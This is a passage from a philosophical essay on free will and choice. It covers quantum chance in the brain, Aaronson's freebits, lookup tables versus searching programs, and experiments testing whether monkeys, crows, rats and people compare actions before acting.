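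Some of what looks like noise may also have causes that nobody has measured. A neuron may respond differently to the same picture shown twice because the animal was paying attention only one of those times. *Neural Code* describes a continuing dispute over how much of the variation has such causes. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram claims that better measurements have increasingly revealed exact deterministic rules where earlier measurements suggested randomness, though he says so only in a short note.

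Noise in the brain need not be quantum noise. In classical physics, the jostling of molecules is deterministic and only looks random because there are too many molecules to track. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) thinks ion channels might amplify quantum events, but he doesn't know how much of their randomness is quantum in origin.

The eye provides a clearer case. In 1942 Selig Hecht and his colleagues found that people could see a flash when the retina's light-sensitive cells absorbed only 5 to 14 photons. Quantum physics gives only a probability that a cell will absorb a given photon, so quantum chance can affect whether someone says "I saw it". But this chance affects what the person sees, not how they decide what to do about it. A sensitive camera wired to an alarm also amplifies the effect of single photons.

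### Where chance could help

Libertarians in philosophy believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. They have to explain where chance could enter a decision and help make it free.

In a two-stage model, chance affects which options come to mind, and the person then selects one for her reasons. William James proposed an early version in 1884. Whether McCarthy's driver remembers that there is a bus might be a matter of chance. If she does, she compares it with the car and the bicycle in the ordinary way.

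This is plausible as psychology, but computers can do it too. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A computer can try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random, until it reaches 81, the square of 8 + 1. In the random search, the computer picks each number by chance and then applies a fixed test to it. A two-stage model also doesn't give libertarians all that they want, because the driver has no control over which options come to mind, and her reasons may then determine what she does.

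Robert Kane puts the chance in the decision itself. He imagines a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that this conflict makes her brain so unstable that tiny undetermined events can tip the decision either way. Whichever she chooses, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, and for her own reasons. Torn decisions like this one are the undetermined, character-forming choices that Kane thinks free will requires.

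The usual reply is the luck objection. Suppose we could rewind the world a thousand times to the moment before the businesswoman decides, and she stopped to help in about half the reruns. Her reasons, character and efforts would be the same every time, so nothing about her would explain why she helped in one rerun and walked on in another. Being undetermined therefore doesn't make the outcome any more her own.

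Kane answers with the case of a man who tries to smash a glass table in a rage. It is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it does, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance broke it. Kane is right about this, and the case shows that chance need not remove responsibility. But the man would have had more control over the table if his blow had been certain to break it. Similarly, Kane has shown that the businesswoman can act for her reasons even if chance plays a part, but not that chance gives her any control she would otherwise lack.

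### Anscombe on intentional action

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe agreed that chance is not freedom, but she thought that there could be no freedom without it. In a 1971 lecture, reprinted as *Causality and determination* (Anscombe, 2002), she argued that an effect comes from its cause, but the cause need not make it inevitable. One of her examples is a bomb wired to explode if a Geiger counter reaches a certain reading. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach it, but if it does, the reading causes the explosion. An undetermined decision can therefore have causes, including the person's reasons, so an event need not be either determined or uncaused.

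Her stronger claim is that determinism might exclude even the intentional behaviour of animals that we don't call free. Mayr (2022) explains in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)* that Anscombe's main argument for this comes from a later essay. We say that a cat crouches because it has seen a mouse. If earlier states of the cat's particles strictly determine what those particles do, Anscombe thinks that only the particles cause the crouching, and that talk of what the cat saw is just a convenient way of speaking. On this view, a deterministic robot could not act intentionally either, however cleverly it was built.

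Mayr replies with a possibility that the philosopher Humphreys described. Several small-scale states might fuse into a single larger one and stop existing separately. The larger state, rather than the smaller ones, would then cause what happened next. But the smaller states could still determine the fusion, and the larger state could determine its effects, so the larger state would make a difference even though the whole process was deterministic.

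Humphreys's illustration is quantum entanglement, and nobody has shown that anything similar happens in a cat that sees a mouse. So Mayr has found a gap in Anscombe's inference but has not shown that what the cat sees matters in a deterministic world. But it is also hard to see how indeterminism would help Anscombe. If particles alone cause what happens when the laws fix their next state, they seem to do so equally when the laws fix only the probabilities.

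Anscombe also considered the objection that free choices would disturb those probabilities, the difficulty Eccles faced. She replied that the same kind of action need not go with the same small physical events each time. She imagined a glass box of tiny coloured particles that someone keeps shaking, in which the name of a soft drink always stays visible. Any small region might look like a random mixture. But the laws of chance apply to the whole box as well as to each region, and they make it extremely improbable that the name would always stay visible.

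### A computer with dice

Even if chance were enough to make something a chooser, engineers could easily add it to a computer. Turing described a digital computer with a random element, which could be told to throw a die and store the result. He noted that people sometimes said such a machine had free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He added that an observer usually couldn't tell whether a machine had a random element, because a machine that used the digits of π would look much the same.

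Aaronson makes a similar point about a robot that takes random numbers from the decay of atoms. Suppose someone replaces these with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come from a deterministic program. Nobody would notice a change in the robot's behaviour, and it would be odd to say the robot had lost its freedom.

The robot would still differ from a person. An engineer could record the numbers from the decaying atoms, copy the robot's program into a second robot, and feed it the same numbers and the same signals from outside. The second robot would do exactly what the first had done. Nobody knows how to do this with a brain, and Aaronson suggests that it may be impossible.

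### Aaronson's freebits

If a company could scan the driver's brain and run perfect copies of it, it could make an offer to a copy and learn what she would say before she heard the offer. It could then reset the copy and try a better offer. Ordinary chance in her brain would not prevent this. The copies might disagree, but if 700 out of 1,000 accepted the offer, the company would know she had about a 70% chance of accepting it.

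Aaronson is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which nobody could know even the odds. He calls it Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. Aaronson uses it to question the familiar argument that every event is either determined or random, and that neither kind is free. That argument assumes that random events have definite probabilities, but some events may not have any that we could ever discover.

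Quantum physics already limits copying. A qubit is a quantum system that gives 0 or 1 when someone measures it. We can write its state as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and if a and b are ordinary numbers, the chance of getting 0 is a² and the chance of getting 1 is b². Two independent copies of the qubit would have the joint state

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

Quantum processes are linear, which means that their effect on a superposition follows from their effect on each part. So a machine that copies 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 must turn a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. Measuring whether each qubit is 0 or 1 then always gives the same result for both. A true copy would produce two independent qubits, each in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and their results would sometimes differ unless a or b is zero. Therefore no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown qubit, which is known as the no-cloning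 theorem.

The theorem is not enough for Aaronson's purpose, because if we know how a device prepares its qubits, we can prepare as many more as we like and work out the odds without copying any. He therefore proposes freebits, which are qubits whose states nobody could know even as probabilities. No known process could make one, because anyone who understood the process could calculate the odds. Freebits would have to date from the beginning of the universe and have left no trace since on anything large enough to serve as a record. Aaronson suggests they might include some of the photons left over from the Big Bang.

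The brain would also have to be sensitive to freebits. A freebit might affect whether a sodium channel opened, and the brain would have to amplify that small difference into a different decision quickly enough to matter. Aaronson doesn't suppose that the brain is a quantum computer and, unlike Penrose, he doesn't suppose that it follows laws no computer could simulate. But he does accept the strange consequence that, since nothing recorded the state of a freebit before the decision, we could equally say that the decision settles what that state had been all along. This resembles Drescher's claim that he has a choice about a property the universe had a billion years ago.

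Aaronson describes several discoveries that would count against his proposal:

- Neuroscientists might find a clean division in the brain between the signals that matter and the noise beneath them, like the division in a digital chip. A copy could then leave out the noise.
- Physicists might show that facts which someone could in principle have recorded fix the odds of every quantum event in the brain.
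- Someone might build a machine that scans people without harming them and then gives accurate probabilities for what they will do.

He claims only that physics has not ruled out freebits or their use by brains. Nobody has detected a freebit, and the evidence that synaptic noise averages out makes it less likely that a single one often changes a decision.

An obvious objection is that the weather may amplify tiny events as much as a brain does. Aaronson replies that he is proposing only a necessary condition for freedom, which things that aren't free could also meet.

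Aaronson also considers an artificial intelligence that gets its random numbers from a gerbil in a box. If gerbils are unpredictable in his sense, then so is the combined system, but it seems absurd that adding a gerbil should make an AI free. He answers that an engineer could replace the gerbil with another source of numbers without changing the AI's intelligence, whereas he thinks a brain may not be separable from its source of unpredictability in this way. This explains why a brain might be harder to copy than the AI, but not why being hard to copy should make it better at choosing. The driver's freebits would not depend on her reasons for taking the car, just as the gerbil's behavior does not depend on the AI's reasons, so the luck objection applies to freebits too.

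### Predictable choices

Aaronson accepts that a predictable person might still be free, according to Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*, which describes a prediction game he devised. The article adds that a computer could predict most of a person's decisions if quantum effects matter little in the brain.

List goes further and denies that free will requires any unpredictability. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he always orders non-alcoholic ones at bars. His friends can predict his order because they understand his reasons. It would be strange to say that he makes a choice only when they predict wrongly. We often admire this kind of predictability, as when we are sure that a friend will keep a promise.

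A company that used copies of a person's brain to predict his drink order would not need to know his reasons, as his friends do when they predict him. But its prediction would still rely on the process by which he chooses, because the copy would order the drink out of the same preference. Such exact prediction would be dangerous, because a company or government could use it to manipulate people. This is a good reason to want brains to be hard to copy, even if it has no bearing on whether they choose.

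List also applies his distinction between levels of description to computers. If the driver can take either the car or the bicycle even though the physics of her brain is deterministic, an AI system with deterministic circuits could also have more than one option open to it.

### No shortcut

A deterministic process can also be unpredictable because there is no quick way to work out what it will do. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 does have a shortcut, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum directly. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out the result is to go through the steps.

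His best-known candidate is a row of black and white cells that follow a rule known as Rule 30. A cell's colour at each step depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours at the previous step. If the cell and its right-hand neighbour were both white, it takes the colour its left-hand neighbour had. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that neighbour's colour. If the row starts with a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no known pattern. Nobody has found a shortcut or proved that none exists.

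Wolfram thinks that irreducibility explains why our own behaviour seems free to us. Even someone who knew all the rules of the driver's brain might have to work through everything it does to find out what she will do. If so, no formula could skip her deliberation. But the same could be true of a program, so irreducibility would not separate brains from computers.

Rule 30's unpredictability is also much weaker than the kind Aaronson has in mind. Anyone who has the starting row can run Rule 30 on a faster computer and learn the colour of the millionth cell in the middle column before a slower computer reaches it. Freebits would prevent such prediction, because nobody could copy the starting state.

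A program can also be hard to predict simply because we don't know what is in it. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its earlier answers how it would respond to a new number, though he could do so himself by running the program again. Though both are hard to predict, neither Turing's program nor Rule 30 compares the results of different actions.

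## Does choosing depend on behaviour, on size or on internal organisation?

Drescher's agent compares results, but someone who only watched it walk to the fruit couldn't know that, because a much simpler agent could make the same move. To tell the two apart, we have to ask what each would have done in other circumstances.

### Fruit, a cliff and three agents

Drescher's agent, here called the searcher, has the fruit on its right and the cliff on its left. A second agent beside it has a single rule, "go right". Both go right and reach the fruit.

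If we swap the fruit and the cliff, the searcher goes left and the agent with the rule walks over the edge. Now suppose we put everything back, give both agents parachutes and change the goal to reaching the valley floor. The searcher goes left and jumps. The agent with the rule has no goal to change, so it goes right again.

A third agent, with the rule "go towards the fruit", copes with the swap but not with the new goal.

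| Fruit is on the | Goal | Searcher | "Go right" | "Go towards the fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | fruit | right | right | right |
| left | fruit | left | right (wrong) | left |
| right | valley | left | right (wrong) | right (wrong) |
| left | valley | right | right | left (wrong) |

Each of the simple rules gives the right move in two of the four cases, but "go right" does so only by luck, since its move never changes. So the number of successes is a poor measure of counterfactual sensitivity. An agent that tossed a coin would often change its move, but not in response to where the fruit was.

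A better definition is relative to a range of possible changes to an agent's situation, its goals or the effects of its actions. The agent is counterfactually sensitive over that range if it would switch to a different action whenever one of those changes made that action better for its goal. No agent is sensitive to every change. If someone secretly reversed the searcher's controls, so that the command "right" moved it left, it would fall off the cliff the first time, just as a person would crash a car whose steering had been secretly reversed.

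### A table that passes every test

A fourth agent stores the first three columns of the table above. It finds the row that matches its surroundings and its goal, and makes the move listed there. It does exactly what the searcher does in all four cases. If we add a test with reversed controls, the agent's maker can add four more rows. A particular table may fail a new test, but for any finite set of tests, some table passes them all.

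This is a problem for anyone who thinks that counterfactual sensitivity is enough for choice. McCarthy thinks it is not. His look-up program for noughts and crosses makes exactly the same moves as a program that looks ahead, but he says it makes no choices, because a system's free will "depends on its structure and not just on its behavior".

McCarthy's verdict seems right if choosing means selecting an action for the sake of what it would bring about. The searcher stays away from the edge because it predicts a fall, while the table agent predicts nothing. We could see the difference by altering their programs, assuming there is a fact about which program a mechanism runs. Changing the searcher's score for falling would change its moves wherever there was a cliff, whereas changing one entry in the table would change only one move.

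### Block's talking machine

The philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Block argued against the idea behind the test, that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and so on. The machine would pass the test, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

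The same method could in principle control a robot's movements. Block points out that an intelligent creature could have eyes that send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many series of a given length, and programmers could list a response to each. Even a tiny eye with 100 dots could send 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different pictures, and about 10³⁰¹ different series of ten pictures. But a robot that used such a list could act sensibly in every situation without comparing any actions.

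Some philosophers think the machine's behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that this lack is due to the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One weakness in its conversation is that it can't discuss this morning's news if its conversations were all recorded last year. Block answers that a castaway couldn't either, and castaways are intelligent. Appealing to behaviour doesn't help with the two noughts-and-crosses programs, because they make the same move in every position. If only one of them chooses, the difference can't be in their play.

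### Did the table's maker do the choosing?

The table may play good moves because its maker chose them. Someone who fills in a table for noughts and crosses has to work out a good move for each position, perhaps by running the program that looks ahead. That person or program compares the moves before the game starts, and the table stores only the results. Block says much the same about his machine. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers may remember that their colleague Jones thought of it.

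Block also tells a story, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true, about a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's moves in his game against the second, and the second's replies in his game against the first. Both opponents face brilliant moves that he did not come up with himself.

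Block thinks a computer's intelligence can be its own even though people wrote its program. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, they don't think of its solutions in advance, just as IBM's engineers didn't think of Deep Blue's moves. Similarly, our intelligence is ours even though our parents helped to make us intelligent.

But the maker's role can't be the reason the table doesn't choose. Block adds in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and nobody had thought of its replies. He says it is unintelligent because it processes information in the most elementary way. The same applies to choice. If the table for noughts and crosses had come about by accident, it still wouldn't be comparing moves, even though nobody had chosen them.

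### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett offers the main alternative. We usually predict what people will do by working out what they believe and want and then asking what it would be rational for them to do. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and it works on machines too. Someone playing against a chess program can assume that it wants to win and so predict that it will protect its queen, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs, whatever its internal machinery.

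This view is attractive because it would be absurd to decide that Martians who talked, traded and made films as we do had no minds just because their brains worked differently. Block agrees about the Martians. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour are too simple to count as intelligent, which does not require all intelligent creatures to work in the same way.

But the intentional stance works equally well for predicting both noughts and crosses programs. We can expect either of them to block a row of two because it doesn't want to lose. If successful prediction is all that matters, both programs want to win and both choose their moves. Someone could accept this, but they would then be using "choose" for something that involves no comparison of actions.

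Dennett seems to want more than good behaviour. At a conference in 1978, he responded to Block's argument by suggesting an amended definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the work. Block says he accepts this amendment, which rules out a giant table. But he points out that it is a condition on how a system produces its responses, so it gives up the claim that only behaviour counts.

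### How big the tables would be

A table for noughts and crosses is small, because only 5,478 positions can occur in a game. For chess, Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there were about 10⁴³ possible positions. More recently, the computer scientist John Tromp used random samples to estimate that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would need about a billion billion times the present age of the universe to finish a table for chess.

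Chess programs look up moves in tables when few pieces are left. McCarthy wrote in 2005 that this was infeasible with more than five pieces on the board. Programmers have since completed tables for seven, but each extra piece makes the table roughly a hundred times larger, and a game starts with thirty-two.

Block's own figures for conversation are far larger. He starts with an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, so there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

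Block replies that his machine needs to be only logically possible. If being intelligent just meant being able to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine that could do so would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and it isn't one. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but a behavioural test can be good evidence of intelligence without defining it. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, defends the Turing test along these lines and introduces his paper arguing that no machine could pass the test by memorising the answers. If he is right, we can infer from a long, sensible conversation that the replies don't come from a lookup table.

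### A difference of degree that may be a difference of kind

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests that the size of these tables may matter in a deeper way. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory a task requires grow with its size, n. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the time or memory it needs grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. When n increases from 10 to 100, n² increases from 100 to 10,000, while 2ⁿ increases from 1,024 to about 10³⁰.

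In noughts and crosses, a table can grow very quickly as the board gets larger. A board with n rows and n columns has up to 3 to the power n² arrangements, which is about 43 million for four rows, 847 billion for five, and 5 × 10⁴⁷ for ten. The text of a program that looks ahead would hardly get longer.

Aaronson argues that gaps like this are so large that we have to treat them as differences of quality as well as quantity. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Both tasks are finite, but nobody would call the second just more of the first. This gap matters for finite things like brains and laptops, whereas the boundary between fixed memory and unlimited tape concerned a machine that nobody can build. Small improvements in technology don't remove Aaronson's gap.

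Some critics of the philosopher John Searle have used this gap to say which machines have minds. Searle argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. His critics answered that this was true of a giant lookup table, but that no such table could exist. To explain how a program small enough to exist could hold the same conversation, they said, we would have to suppose that it had concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this answer extremely interesting because it implies that two systems could behave identically and yet only one have a mind, because only that one was efficient. He is reluctant to take a position on it.

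His caution is sensible, because a system can be efficient without choosing, or choose without being efficient. A table for noughts and crosses fits easily on a phone but compares nothing. A program that examined every line of play to the end of a chess game would compare a great deal, but very inefficiently. Real chess programs stop after a limited number of moves and estimate who is ahead. This postpones the explosion but doesn't avoid it, since looking further ahead still multiplies the work. Block uses this distinction between postponing and avoiding against Dennett's amendment. If an intelligent system has to avoid exponential explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our own thinking may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a table that lasts through a reasonable test may qualify.

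Block also describes a computer that imitates someone by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. It could run for years without a combinatorial explosion, since it keeps solving the same equations. He thinks it would arguably not be intelligent, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. This case is harder than the table, because the calculation would have parts corresponding to every step of the person's thinking, including any comparisons she made.

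Size is more useful as evidence. A system that acts well in far more situations than it could store answers for must be working something out, though not necessarily the results of its actions. McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program would have to consider alternatives, because a complete table of moves was infeasible. Researchers have since trained neural networks that play strong chess without searching through future moves, so a program can do without both the table and the search. To find out whether such a network compares actions in some less obvious way, researchers have to experiment on the network itself.

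### Does free will need complexity?

According to McCarthy, Dennett argues that a system must be complex to have free will. Reason's *Freedom Evolves*, a review of Dennett's 2003 book, describes how Dennett thinks that complexity arose. Bacteria can move away from toxins and towards food, and natural selection built higher and higher levels of freedom on this simple ability. Long-range senses, for example, let birds avoid distant dangers. But birds and most other animals are still "situation-action machines", very different from people.

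McCarthy agreed that human free will evolved, but he wanted to find the simplest system with any free will. He thought greedy John, who has two possible actions and prefers more money to less, might be about as simple as such a system can get. His reasons were partly methodological. AI researchers start with simple cases because they can program only what they understand, and McCarthy recommended that philosophers do the same.

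McCarthy and Dennett also start from different ideas of freedom. McCarthy imagines a species whose members sometimes suffer eye injuries because they have no blink reflex. If the species evolves the reflex, its members can often avoid these injuries, which Dennett would count as an increase in what is "evitable". McCarthy sees no free will in a blink, and Dennett told him by email that it involved no significant free will in Dennett's own sense either. They still disagree about whether something as simple as greedy John could have free will.

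Dennett has a point if free will includes everything that people value about their own. Greedy John can't ask himself whether he should care so much about money, and a system that could ask this would need to be more complicated. But McCarthy claims only that John selects actions by their results, which a simpler system can do. Having more parts is not enough for this kind of selection, since a table with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries would have vastly more parts than a brain and still only look things up. If by complexity Dennett means the right kind of organisation, he and McCarthy disagree about how much organisation free will requires.

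### The wasp at the burrow

For decades, philosophers and cognitive scientists have used a digger wasp called *Sphex* as their standard example of an animal that only seems to act intelligently. In the best-known account, from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, the wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and checks again. Wooldridge wrote that she never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in, and that one experimenter moved the cricket forty times with the same result.

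The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine, and Dennett used it to describe the fear that we are like the wasp and only seem to be free. Like swapping the fruit and the cliff, the experiment changes one feature of the situation to see whether the animal's behaviour changes too.

But *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the textbook version to its source and shows that it misreports the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who described the experiment in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket forty times, but wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on several days around 1900, and each time she changed her routine after they had moved her prey between four and seven times. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result,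 although his apparent source, a popular book on biology, reported it in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty trials.

In 1985 the biologist Jane Brockmann published the most systematic study that Keijzer describes. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated their check every time. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the endless repetition does happen, but not usually.

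The repetition may not be stupid either. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Some other digger wasps go into the burrow just to turn round. Digger wasps can also be flexible. In one species, the female looks after several nests at once, inspects each, and adjusts the number of caterpillars she brings to what she found there, even a day later.

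Keijzer suggests that the story lasted partly because people with opposite views could use it. Fabre, who rejected evolution, used it to distinguish instinct from real intelligence. Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too.

The better evidence doesn't settle whether a wasp chooses. A wasp that stops checking after the fourth attempt may have compared her options or followed a further rule, such as "skip the check after several interruptions". A wasp that always checks may be following the routine that usually works best. As with the look-up table, different processes could produce the same behaviour.

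### When people stop comparing

People acquire such routines through practice. McCarthy's driver may have thought carefully about her route to work in her first week, but after a year she turns left at the lights without thinking. One Saturday she means to go to the shops and finds herself halfway to the office. Like the agent with the rule "go towards the fruit", she acts as before even though her goal has changed.

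Unlike that agent, the driver can go back to comparing routes if the road is closed. Similarly, a chess grandmaster plays the opening moves from memory and starts to calculate only when her opponent does something unexpected. Many chess programs also begin with a stored list of openings, search ahead in the middle of the game, and look up moves in a table when only a few pieces are left.

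## Which animals and machines have been shown to compare actions before acting?

The driver can tell us that she compared two routes, but an animal can't tell us what it considered. McCarthy thought that almost no animals ever compare the consequences of their actions, and he proposed an experiment with apes that might prove him wrong.

The ape can push a lever left or right to knock a prize off one side of a shelf. The prize then hits a baffle, a plate that deflects it to either the ape or a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. With one baffle, the ape could succeed just by learning which way to push for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggested a series of six baffles with two settings each, for a total of 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. The ape would practise on 32 of them and then face the other 32. If it got those right without further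 trial and error, he thought we could reasonably conclude that it foresaw the prize's path.

An ape that had only memorised the practice arrangements would have to guess on the new ones, and would get about 16 of the 32 right. A much higher score would rule out memorisation, but the ape could still be following a short rule. Suppose that each baffle either leaves the prize on its side or sends it across to the other. The prize then ends up on the side where it started if an even number of baffles send it across, and on the opposite side if the number is odd. An ape could therefore succeed every time by counting those baffles, without picturing the prize. Learning this rule would be remarkable for an ape, but a small program could follow it easily.

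Even an ape that did picture the prize might consider the outcome of only one action. If it saw that pushing left would feed its rival, it could push right without working out what that would do. Showing that an animal or a machine compares actions therefore means establishing three things: that it represents a future outcome, that it represents the outcomes of several actions, and that comparing those outcomes makes it act as it does. The third is the hardest to establish, because it requires changing how good one outcome looks to the system and seeing whether it switches to another action. A chess program that searches ahead passes this test easily, because changing the value it gives to losing a queen changes its moves.

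### Monkeys and falling balls

In *Monkeys engage in visual simulation to solve complex problems*, Ahuja, Yusif Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) came close to McCarthy's design with a computer game called Planko. Two macaques saw a ball above a field of randomly arranged planks and pressed one of two buttons to predict which of two catchers it would land in. The ball then fell, and a correct prediction earned juice. Every test board was new, so the monkeys couldn't rely on memory of the answer.

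At first the monkeys struggled whenever the researchers added planks. One mastered boards with a single plank but fell back to chance with two, as we would expect if it were using a crude rule. After about 25 training sessions, both monkeys stayed accurate as the researchers quickly went from two planks to ten. They still did worse on boards where a slight shift in the planks would send the ball to the other catcher. This would fit with them tracing the ball's path, because small tracing errors matter most on those boards.

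The researchers also trained two artificial neural networks to play, and the results bear out McCarthy's worry about learned rules. Both networks beat chance on the monkeys' boards. The researchers tried to work out 16 points on the ball's path from each network's internal activity. For one network, they could locate 12 of the points better than they could from the picture of the board alone. For the other, they could do this for only one point, so that network was apparently predicting the catcher from the general arrangement of the planks. The monkeys tended to make mistakes on boards where the path-tracing network was uncertain, but their mistakes didn't match the other network's uncertainty.

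Brain scans support this. Areas that respond to motion were more active when a monkey predicted the ball's fall on a motionless screen than when it judged which way the planks were tilted. But the scans come from one animal, because the other became afraid of the scanner. The monkeys were also predicting the path of a ball they couldn't affect. Planko is good evidence that monkeys can represent a future event, but it doesn't show that they compare the effects of their own actions.

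Experiments with tools come closer to showing that animals compare actions before acting. *Fairly flexible* describes a task in which an animal gets food by pulling out the rods that hold it up. On their first trial, 11 of 13 chimpanzees and gorillas pulled only the rods beneath the food, as did 7 of 23 monkeys. First-trial success rules out trial and error with the apparatus, though an ape might simply pull whatever is under food. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and let them reach the apparatus ten minutes after that. The researchers concluded that the crows could select a tool for a particular later use.

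A common objection is that training can make an object attractive in itself. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans would pick an object they could later trade for food, but the paper accepts that they may have picked it because it had so often gone with a reward. Failures are also hard to interpret. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning* (Martin-Ordas, 2020), people were given a problem that required two tools, and even adults struggled to select both before they started using one.

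### Food that a rat no longer wants

Some of the best evidence that animals act to get results comes from rats. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes a typical outcome-devaluation experiment, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then puts the rat off the food, either by letting it eat its fill or by teaching it to associate the food with something unpleasant. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces anything.

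The experimenter withholds the food so that the rat can't learn anything new about pressing. A rat with the situation-action rule "press when there is a lever" should press as much as before, since nothing bad has ever happened to it at the lever. A rat that presses because it expects the food should immediately press less.

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another for free. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one or the other. Pressing fell more when the illness followed the earned food, so the illness alone doesn't explain the result. Adams later found that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they disliked them, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing, apparently out of habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*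 notes that later experiments repeated this finding.

In the 1990s, Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gave rats a choice between pressing a lever for one food and pulling a chain for another. After eating their fill of one food, the rats favoured the action that had earned the other food. Rats with damage to part of the frontal cortex did not show this preference.

These rats could count as comparing their options even if each food's appeal only sets the strength of an urge and the stronger urge wins, because greedy John does little more than that when he compares two sums of money. It is less clear that the rats predict anything, since wanting a food may simply trigger the movement that used to go with it. But rats also press less if the food starts to arrive just as often when they don't press. This suggests that they are sensitive to the effect of pressing, so McCarthy was probably too pessimistic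 about animals.

The evidence that practice turns such actions into habits is weaker. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol over at least 100 training sessions still pressed less if they had just had some. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the experimenter doesn't put people off the reward thoroughly enough, they will keep working for it because they still want it, and the experimenter will mistake this for habit. An animal that stops pressing therefore provides clearer evidence than one that continues.

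### A game with two steps

Psychologists have tried to measure how much people's choices depend on looking ahead. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) asked 17 volunteers to play a game of 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. There, they chose between two more symbols, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

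Suppose a volunteer picks symbol A, which usually leads to a pink screen, but this time she gets the blue screen and wins there. If she repeats whatever pays, she will pick A again. If she thinks about where the symbols lead, she will switch to B, which is the better way to get back to blue. Say that the win raises her estimate of the blue screen's chance of paying from 0.5 to 0.6, while her estimate for pink stays at 0.5. The values of the two symbols are then:

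- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

Psychologists call it "model-free" learning when someone repeats actions that were rewarded, and "model-based" learning when they work out where each action is likely to lead. The volunteers' choices showed signs of both, with median weights of 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones in the statistical model that fitted best. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both kinds of learning in about the same proportions as the choices, although Daw and colleagues had expected it to reflect only model-free learning.

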